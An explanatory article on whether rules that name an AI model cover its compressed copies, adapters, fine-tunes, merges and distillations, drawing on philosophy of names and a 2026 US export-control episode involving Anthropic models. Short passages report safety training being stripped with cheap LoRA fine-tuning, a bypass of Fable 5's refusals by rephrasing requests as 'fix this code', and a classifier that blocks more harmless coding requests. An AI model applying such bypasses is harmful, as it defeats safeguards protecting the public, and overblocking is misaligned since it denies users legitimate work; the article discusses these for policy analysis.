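# How rules that cover a named AI model treat its fine-tunes, merges and distillations

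## What are checkpoints, fine-tunes, merges and distillations?

Some laws and government orders on artificial intelligence name the model they cover or its maker, while others describe a class of models by the amount of computation used to train them or by their scores on a test. Either way, the wording may not make clear whether the rule still applies when someone alters a covered model or uses it to make another. A company might train the model a little further, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, blend it with another model, or use its answers to teach a new one. The result usually has a new name and often a new owner. Whether the rule covers it depends largely on what the company did to the model, and the techniques differ more than their names suggest.

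### Weights, compute and safeguards

A trained AI model is, for most practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Software combines the weights with the user's text or image, layer by layer, to compute the output, so the weights determine what the model does. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of "AI model" were few and inconsistent. They propose defining a model as its trained weights plus its architecture, the layout that fixes how the weights fit together. They define an AI system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

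Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which slightly improves the model's predictions on a batch of data. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. A single training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints. The developer typically takes a late one, trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and releases the result.

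A base model is the model that someone starts from when making another, and it may itself have been made from an earlier one. In an example from *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, is the base of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the base of a compressed version that a different account uploaded. A model's lineage is the chain of models it descends from. A derivative is any model made from another by copying, altering, merging or distilling it.

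Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight per token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 100 billion weights on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The same rule applies to later training, which involves the same weights and usually far fewer tokens. Regulators have used compute as a stand-in for capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites the EU AI Act, which presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and the former US Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

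Safeguards restrict what users can get from a model. Refusal training changes the model's weights. Filters that scan requests and answers are part of the surrounding system, as are limits on who may have an account. A developer can therefore sell one model under two names with different safeguards. Anthropic did so in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and a restricted set of customers.

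Who can alter a model depends mainly on who holds the weights. If the developer keeps them and serves the model over the internet, customers can send requests and sometimes pay for fine-tuning, which the developer runs on its own machines. If the developer publishes the weights (an open-weight model), anyone with suitable hardware can alter them in any way. Toh and Jain write that a developer hosting a model can monitor its use, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw the model after release. The developer can't do any of this to a copy that someone has downloaded.

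### From exact copy to distillation

To compare the techniques, suppose a company trains a base model called Alder with 2×10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights.

An exact copy of Alder has identical weights and behaves the same way when run with the same software. Anyone with the file can make a copy and rename it, which takes only storage and bandwidth. A customer who can use a model only through an interface cannot copy it because, barring theft, the file never leaves the developer's servers.

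A compressed, or quantised, copy stores each weight less precisely. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, which allows 65,536 values, while 4 bits allow only 16. Compression software chooses a step size for each small block of weights and rounds every weight to the nearest level, so with a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to a little over a quarter of its size. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, notes that quantised versions are often smaller or faster than the full-precision checkpoints, which may make them easier to deploy and share. The simplest methods need no training, and compressing a small model takes minutes to hours on one machine. Volunteers do much of this work. Alder-Q is a 4-bit copy of Alder. Almost every weight in it differs from the corresponding weight in Alder, but its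 maker wanted it to behave just as Alder does.

To make an adapter, a developer freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which the software applies on top. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 trains two much smaller matrices, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the block. The software multiplies the two matrices and adds the result to the original block. The developer can publish the adapter as a small separate file, but it is useless without the base model it fits. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of LoRAs on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, each trained on top of one particular base model.

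Adapters cost little to train, and a small one can change a model's behaviour a lot. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who used LoRA to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of compute. They also cite Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning interface, so removing protections does not always require access to the weights. However, a developer that hosts the model can notice such an attack and cut off the customer.

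Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes some or all of its weights. The modifier shows the model new examples, such as legal questions with good answers, and runs the same adjustment procedure that produced the model. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) catalogued 48 ways of adapting a trained model in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*. They found that people use "fine-tuning" for updates to every weight, for training that freezes some layers, and for adapters, and that the EU AI Act contains no technical definition of the term. Developers fine-tune their own models before release. Customers can fine-tune a model if its developer offers an interface for doing so, and anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights. Alder-F is another company's fine-tune of Alder, made with 2×10^22 FLOP. That is one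 ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Alder, and within the budget of a small firm.

Continued training uses the same procedure as fine-tuning at a much larger scale. It usually uses broad material, such as a new language or a few years of newer text, while fine-tuning tends to aim at a task or a manner of answering. No technical boundary separates the two. Anyone with the weights can try continued training, but the cost limits it to organisations with a large computing cluster. Alder-C is another company's continued training of Alder with 8×10^25 FLOP, 40% of the original amount. That is more compute than many developers use for a whole model. Because Alder-C started from Alder's weights, the training behind it totals 2.8×10^26 FLOP.

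A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually with little or no further training. The simplest merge is an average: for each position in the file, add the two models' numbers and halve the sum. An ordinary computer can do this for small models, and the modifier needs no training data. But the parents must be compatible. *Model Merging* (2026) states as a key assumption that all the models in a merge are fine-tuned versions of the same base, since merging arbitrary models is not feasible. Alder-M is the average of Alder-F and Alder-C, so it has two parents and one grandparent. (The label has a wider use too. Wei and colleagues' data record Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge of a Google image model and a Qwen language model. Models that different cannot be averaged number by number, so here "merge" must mean something more like joining parts.)

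Distillation is the only one of these techniques that doesn't require copying weights from the old model to the new one. The new model's developer sends a large number of prompts to the old model (the teacher), collects its outputs, and trains the new model (the student) to reproduce them. Someone who also has the teacher's weights can record the probability it gave to every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone. The student can be any size and have any architecture. A paying customer who has access only to an interface can therefore distil a model whose developer has never released its weights, even if the terms of service forbid it.

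Dune is such a student: a smaller model with separate weights, which another company trained on Alder's outputs with 5×10^24 FLOP. Suppose one GPU (the type of chip on which most AI training runs) performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Then:

- 5×10^24 ÷ (4×10^14) = 1.25×10^10 GPU-seconds
- 1.25×10^10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 3.47 million GPU-hours
- 3.47 million × $2 ≈ $6.9 million

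Dune cost about $7 million to train, excluding staff, failed experiments and the price of Alder's answers. At the same rates, Alder cost about $278 million. People disagree about whether the law should treat Dune as a derivative of Alder.

| Model | How its maker produced it | Relation to Alder's weights | New training compute | Share of Alder's compute | Compute cost at the same rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
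| Alder | Training from scratch | – | 2×10^26 FLOP | 100% | $278 million |
| Alder-Q | 4-bit compression | The same weights, rounded | Practically none | About 0% | Negligible |
| Alder-F | Fine-tuning | Alder's weights, adjusted | 2×10^22 FLOP | 0.01% | $28,000 |
| Alder-C | Continued training | Alder's weights, adjusted at length | 8×10^25 FLOP | 40% | $111 million |
| Alder-M | Averaging Alder-F and Alder-C | A mixture of two adjusted sets | Practically none | About 0% | Negligible |
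| Dune | Distillation | None in common | 5×10^24 FLOP | 2.5% | $7 million |

Developers can also combine these techniques. If a developer fine-tunes a small open model on Alder's answers, the resulting model descends from the small model through its weights and from Alder through the answers it was trained on. Compressed copies of fine-tunes are also common.

### How common derivatives are

Most of the public evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. It held more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* ("Hugging Face's latest report") by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Wei and colleagues collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026 and looked for a stated parent. They could link 750,495 models (29%) to a parent. After cleaning the data, they counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502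 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantised models and 14,455 merges, with some models in more than one group.

The true share is probably higher than 29%, because the links depend on what uploaders declare, and a model looks like an original if its uploader left the field blank. *modelDNA* (2026), which proposes a method for checking parentage from samples of the weights, says the record of which model was fine-tuned from which is "almost entirely on the honor system". According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), the field covers distillation as well as ordinary fine-tuning, so the statistics could include a student like Dune alongside a fine-tune like Alder-F.

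Most of these derivatives are built on a small number of base models. In a sample of 4,121 base models, *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of all the fine-tuned models. The most popular base models have changed since then, but derivatives are still concentrated among a few. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 prominent open language models. Qwen's share of the new derivatives they counted rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share built on Meta's Llama family had fallen to 11% by then, from a peak of 44%.

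Counts of Qwen's derivatives vary by source and by what qualifies as a derivative. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gave 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones arriving each day. That same month, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. The late-November figure from 凤凰网 is over 170,000. Growth explains some of the spread, and Alibaba may be counting other platforms as well, but Hugging Face's two March figures come from the same repository and differ only in what qualifies. Lambert and Brand exclude re-uploads in the compressed formats that people use to run models at home, so their count of derivatives might not include a model like Alder-Q.

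A model can have several generations of descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models, including the descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1. That model had 18 direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were compressed copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had derivatives of their own, yet the family tree reached 146 derivatives over five generations. Laufer and colleagues also found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation to the next, and sometimes depart from the original model's terms.

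Few of these models see much use. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) reports in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to Hugging Face's August survey. But organisations as well as hobbyists make derivatives. The same survey found that most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, compressed copies or other adaptations of Chinese models.

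## How can a rule pick out a model, and what does a model's name refer to?

Popular models gain new derivatives every day, so a regulator couldn't cover them all by listing each one. Governments and campaigners have used at least four shorter ways to pick out the models a rule covers: naming a model, describing a class of models, designating models after an official test, and comparing models with a well-known one.

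### Four ways to fix a rule's scope

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models by name, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Naming them let the department act quickly. Officials can control an item by assigning it to a numbered category in the US export rules, but there was no category for model weights. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a Biden-era rule would have created one, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

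A name seems certain because everyone knows which product the government means, but other developers learn little from it. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer called the government's decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing and no agreed threshold for danger. Names also date quickly. By November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, and the name "Fable 5" alone does not settle whether an order that uses it covers the newer model. Sun and colleagues cite ISO 704, an international standard on terminology, under which a definition that only lists instances is inadequate because a definition should identify the features that distinguish a thing from similar things.

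A description does identify such features. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and then applies its compute threshold for systemic risk. Descriptions can cover models that nobody has built yet, and a developer can read them before training starts. They are slow to write, though, and the EU institutions worked on the Act from 2021 to 2024. How certain they are depends on the wording. Sun and colleagues argue that a non-specialist should be able to apply a legal definition from its text alone, and that each element should match something people can observe or document. A FLOP count nearly meets that standard if the developer keeps honest records, but "a wide range of distinct tasks" does not. However, the compute threshold will become outdated sooner than the phrase, as developers learn to get the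 same ability from less compute.

President Trump chose official designation in his executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

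- Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still developing meets the designation.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. (The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported.)
- They can work with the government to choose those partners.

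The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

Designation has the advantage of depending on what a model can do, regardless of how its maker built it, and the agencies can revise their tests without a new order. But when the criteria are classified, the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and the public cannot comment on it. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. The framework was still secret in September, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part. So a company that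 wants to fine-tune somebody else's open-weight model may be unable to find out whether the NSA has designated the original.

It's also unclear what the NSA designates. Developers can bring in models still under development, when a company may be saving new checkpoints every few hours. The order doesn't define "AI model" or settle whether a determination about one checkpoint carries over to the checkpoint the company eventually releases, or to another company's fine-tune of it.

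The best-known rule that identifies models by comparison with a named one never became law. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The comparison was easy to draft and didn't require figures that the signatories lacked, since OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute. But the letter contained no measure of power, so a laboratory could have disputed whether its next model qualified. Models also improve while the point of comparison stays fixed, so a permanent rule with the same wording would by now cover a great many ordinary models.

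A rule can avoid going out of date by defining the models it covers relative to the current best. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models, and calls this a moving benchmark. But under such a definition, an unchanged model can drop out of the class because a competitor has released something better. Someone who fine-tunes last year's best model might then be working on a model the rule no longer covers.

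### Does the description fix the name or give its meaning?

The four methods overlap in practice. Officials usually name a model because of something it can do, and the NSA's process starts with a threshold and ends with a list of particular models. It therefore matters whether the description that led to a name still affects what the rule covers once the rule uses the name. Philosophers of language have debated a very similar question for more than a century.

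In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued against the view, usually credited to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name is shorthand for a description. He called an expression a rigid designator if it picks out the same object in every possible situation where that object exists. "Nixon" is rigid because nobody else could have been Nixon, but "the US President in 1970" is not, because Hubert Humphrey might have won the 1968 election.

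Kripke accepted that people can use a description to introduce a name, but he denied that the description then has to be what the name means. Suppose someone defines a metre as the length of a certain stick, S, at a certain time, t₀. If somebody had heated S just before t₀, it would have been longer, and Kripke holds that it would not have been one metre long. "One metre" rigidly picks out a particular length, and the stick served only to show which length. "The length of S at t₀" isn't rigid, since it would have picked out a greater length in the heated case. So the description fixes the reference of "one metre" without giving its meaning.

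Suppose a government order covers "Alder, the model that can break into bank networks unaided", and the developer then retrains Alder until it can no longer do so.

If the description gives the meaning of the name, the order doesn't cover the retrained model, but it does cover any model that gains the ability, whoever made it and whatever model it was derived from. It covers Alder-F, the other company's fine-tune, if and only if Alder-F can break into bank networks.

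If the description only fixed the reference, the order still covers Alder after the retraining, provided that the retrained model is still Alder, which is a question of identity over time. The order does not cover a competitor's model with the same ability. Whether it covers Alder-F depends on whether Alder-F is part of what the name "Alder" refers to, not on Alder-F's abilities.

"Covered frontier model" has the same two readings. If it means any model that exceeds the threshold, a fine-tune that exceeds it is covered as soon as it exists, even if no official has heard of it. But the order requires the director of the NSA to make a determination, which suggests that a model is covered only after that happens. On that reading, a fine-tune of a designated model needs its own determination, unless officials treat it as the same model.

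### What does the developer point at?

In Kripke's picture, a name starts with a kind of baptism, in which someone attaches it to a thing by pointing or by description. Other people then pick up the name, and each must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks that intention and starts a new use of the name. The baptism of an AI model is usually a launch announcement, and journalists, customers and officials take the name from there. But the announcement covers a file of weights, a set of safeguards and a paid service all at once.

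*The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić 2019) explains the general difficulty using the philosopher Michael Devitt's example of a cat called Nana. The person naming her may see only part of her for a moment, as she peers around a corner. The difficulty is to explain why "Nana" refers to the whole cat and not to the visible part, or to the cat as she was at that moment. Words for kinds raise the same difficulty, because any horse someone points at is also a mammal and a vertebrate. Kim Sterelny named this the qua problem in 1983 (*qua* is Latin for "as", so the speaker names the animal *as* a horse or *as* a mammal). He and Devitt suggested that the namer must think of the thing under some general category, such as "animal" or "material object".

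This concedes something to the description theory, and other philosophers have tried to avoid that concession. Richard Miller proposed in 1992 that a name attaches to the kind whose nature gave the speaker the ability to recognise its members. Jutronić replies that anyone who meets a kangaroo also meets a marsupial, so the encounter can't determine which kind the word names. *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account* (2021) argues that the problem is an illusion and that causal contact alone can be enough.

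Model names look like a hard case for the purely causal view, because people who use the same name can have contact with different things. A customer uses "Alder" for a service that answers requests, while an engineer at the company uses it for a checkpoint. Neither has any reason to notice the difference until a regulator uses the name.

A rule writer can avoid the philosophical problem by stating the category that Devitt and Sterelny thought the namer must have in mind, such as "the weights of Alder" or "the service sold as Alder". Regulators don't always choose the category that fits their complaint. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, a service, over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues note that the data may already have been embedded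 in the model, which the disclosures did not change.

The distinction between types and tokens also applies to models. The word "banana" contains six letters if one counts every letter on the page (tokens) and three if one counts different letters (types). A file of weights on a particular disk is a token, and the sequence of numbers in it is a type that may have thousands of copies. The number of types depends on how finely one sorts. For most purposes, "colour" and "color" are one word, although they are two strings of letters. Similarly, Alder and its 4-bit copy Alder-Q are two sequences of numbers, but someone who sorts more loosely could call them one model.

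In a rule, "Alder" could refer to at least four things: the one weight file on the developer's own servers, every copy of those weights, the weights together with the developer's safeguards, or whatever the developer currently serves under that name.

| What "Alder" stands for | An exact copy under a new name | Another company's fine-tune (Alder-F) | A newer checkpoint that the developer serves as "Alder" |
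|---|---|---|---|
| One weight file | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Every copy of the weights | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The weights plus the developer's safeguards | Covered only if the safeguards come with it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Whatever the developer serves as "Alder" | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Nobody would deliberately write a rule about one file, because copying the file would be enough to escape it. The third reading, in which "Alder" means the weights plus the filters, is worse because someone who strips off the filters no longer has Alder, so the rule doesn't cover the most dangerous version. Yet developers' documents encourage this reading. Sun and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering. OpenAI and Anthropic used to publish model cards too, but switched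 to "system cards" with GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 respectively.

Alder-F is outside the rule on all four readings. If Alder's own developer had made the same fine-tune and served it as "Alder", the last reading would cover it even though the weights would be identical, because that reading depends on the seller and the label.

People sometimes use a model's name more broadly, as a family name. A hobbyist might call a fine-tune of Meta's model "a Llama". Hugging Face uses "Qwen" in much the same way in its wider count of Qwen derivatives, which includes everything with a Qwen tag. In this sense Alder-F is an Alder. A merge that is half Alder, or a compressed copy five generations down, may be one too, because the name doesn't limit how distant a derivative can be. Someone who wants a rule about Alder to cover Alder-F would do better to add words such as "and any model derived from it", and define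 "derived".

### When a name moves to another checkpoint

Kripke's account works well for names that keep the same referent, but in 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans objected that some names change theirs. "Madagascar", or an earlier form of it, originally named part of the African mainland. Europeans misunderstood it and applied it to the island. Marco Polo is usually blamed, but the history is unclear, and *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive shift to the 16th century, some two hundred years after his death. Nobody intended the change. Everyone in the chain meant to use the name as others did, so by Kripke's rough statement of his theory, "Madagascar" should still refer to the mainland.

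Evans also imagined someone accidentally swapping two babies after their mothers had named them. The man everyone later calls Jack is not the baby originally named Jack. A developer could create the same situation by uploading the wrong checkpoint on launch day.

Kripke replied, in a remark McKinsey (1976) quotes, that the name is now so widely used for the island that this use overrides the historical connection. Noonan follows the argument further in *The Problem of Reference Change*. Kripke later distinguished a speaker's general intention to use a name for its usual bearer from the specific intention to talk about a particular thing on one occasion. If someone mistakes Jones for Smith at a distance and says that Smith is raking leaves, the general intention is to talk about Smith, but the specific intention is to talk about the man raking, who is Jones. If a whole community keeps making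 the same mistake, the specific intention can become habitual and replace the general one. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. Noonan concludes that the problem is real and that opponents of the description theory have no obvious solution.

Something similar happens regularly to model names, except that the developer does it on purpose. Developers who sell access over the internet often let customers request a model by an alias, a short name that the developer can redirect to a newer checkpoint. In March 2023, OpenAI's alias "gpt-4" pointed to a checkpoint that the company also labelled "gpt-4-0314", after its date. On 13 June, OpenAI announced that the alias would point to a new checkpoint, "gpt-4-0613", from 27 June. Software that requested "gpt-4" would then get the new checkpoint without any change to its code. Customers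 could still use the old checkpoint for a time by requesting it by its dated name.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested both checkpoints and found that accuracy on one narrow task, telling prime numbers from composite ones, fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, though GPT-4 improved on some other tasks. Suppose a regulator had named "GPT-4" in an order on 1 June 2023. If one traces the name back to its baptism, the order covers the March checkpoint. On Evans's account, the answer changes gradually, because the March checkpoint is still the dominant source of what people know about GPT-4 in early July, but the June one may well be by the following winter. A customer who reads the order and looks for the name in the software would conclude that the order covers whichever model the name "gpt-4" now selects.

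The redirection also fell within the six months for which the Future of Life Institute's letter had requested a pause. Laboratories observing the pause would have had two models called GPT-4 to compare their own against, and the newer one was easier to beat on prime numbers. Kripke included a time in his definition of the metre because a stick's length can vary. The wording "more powerful than GPT-4 as OpenAI served it on 22 March 2023" would have been clumsier, but it would have made clear which GPT-4 the letter referred to.

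### Hashes, snapshots and aliases

The most exact way to identify a set of weights is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. One such formula, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit in the usual computer encoding, begins 185f8db3. Designers of these formulas aim to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. If the developer of Alder published the hash of its weight file, anyone with a file could check whether it was an exact copy, even if it had been renamed.

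A matching hash is strong evidence that a file is Alder, but a mismatch is evidence of almost nothing. Alder-F and Alder-Q don't match, but neither does a copy with one weight trivially changed, or a copy saved in another file format with every number intact. Because an adapter is a separate file, the hash of the base file still matches even when the adapter has changed how the model behaves. If someone adds the adapter's numbers permanently into the weights, the behaviour stays essentially the same but the hash no longer matches. A rule that relied only on hashes would treat the two packages differently.

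Outsiders can't compute a hash of a model that its developer keeps on its own servers. The closest substitute is a dated snapshot identifier such as "gpt-4-0613", with which the developer in effect promises that the label will keep referring to one checkpoint. Customers can't confirm this directly, and the developer may still change the filters around the checkpoint.

| Identifier | What stays fixed | Who can check it | What happens when the developer releases a new checkpoint |
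|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The exact contents of a file | Anyone who holds the file | The new checkpoint has a different hash |
| Dated snapshot | One checkpoint, by the developer's promise | Mainly the developer | The new checkpoint gets a new label |
| Alias | Only the label | Anyone can see the label, but not what is behind it | The developer can redirect the alias |

A rule that names a snapshot may not cover the next release. If the rule names an alias instead, it follows the developer's current product, including any harmless later version, but it may stop covering the old checkpoint as soon as the developer redirects the alias. That is the wrong result if the old weights were the reason for the rule and customers can still request them under a dated label.

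Apart from the hash, the regulated company controls all of this. It decides whether an update is a new model or an improved version of the old one, and when to redirect an alias. It can also sell closely related models under separate names. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, so an order that named only one would have left room to dispute whether it covered the other. The Commerce Department named both. These choices can affect what a rule covers even if the company isn't trying to evade it, since the company would make most of them for marketing or engineering reasons anyway.

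Sun and colleagues favour a proposal by Chin and Holtman that the provider of a new model should define the model's boundaries in its documentation. That would answer the qua problem for each model, and a regulator could refer to the documented boundary. But it would also let the company subject to the rule draw the boundary. Sun and colleagues partly guard against this by insisting that packaging shouldn't affect a provider's status. A company that sells a bundle containing a model still has a model provider's obligations, whatever it calls the bundle. This safeguard concerns the company's duties and doesn't settle which later checkpoints share a name. If the weights are open, the original developer also loses control of the name, because anyone who downloads Alder can rename it.

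## What happened when the US government controlled two models by name?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, three days before the Commerce Department put export controls on both. In its launch post, Anthropic described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model, checked its conversations for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic considered Fable 5's performance in the remaining sessions effectively the same as Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it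 only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

The two names therefore marked a difference in safeguards and customers, but Anthropic didn't always use them consistently. Its launch post describes a planned programme for biologists in one place as Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed, and in another as Mythos 5 with those safeguards removed.

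### From the first letter to the withdrawal

On Friday 12 June, the Trump administration contacted Anthropic about a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts of the next few hours differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and that nobody had previously mentioned a national security threat.

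Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening, in which Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the company couldn't have the model out under such an order.

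Lutnick's written reason was a risk of diversion. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, says officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were also concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. thezvi, citing The Verge, attributes the story to a brief incident some weeks earlier.

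Anthropic also disputed the technical case. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, she says the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review it for security issues. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the patches.

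Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, down to Claude Haiku 4.5. So Amazon's test had extracted nothing that required Fable 5, though the same technique might have worked on something harder. Thezvi suggests settling this by trying the technique on real, unpatched software in which Mythos has found an exploitable flaw that weaker models miss.

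More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and the company's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies on an approved list. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which by the company's own measurements blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and sent the requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three promises Anthropic had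 made, as given in the withdrawal letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can use one to tell a specific company, in private, that it needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a general rule needs, and BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

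- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries.

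Lawyers objected to the order's breadth. The second ground concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to every foreigner. The order kept Fable 5 from British companies as well as Chinese ones, and the administration refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption.

A more basic objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The regulations do treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls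 to remote access, and that bill would be unnecessary if the controls already applied.

The department could have replied that access is equivalent to release because it lets a foreign laboratory distil the model. The Harvard Law Review essay answers this argument by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program. Engineers can do this laboriously, yet the regulations exclude the finished program from deemed exports.

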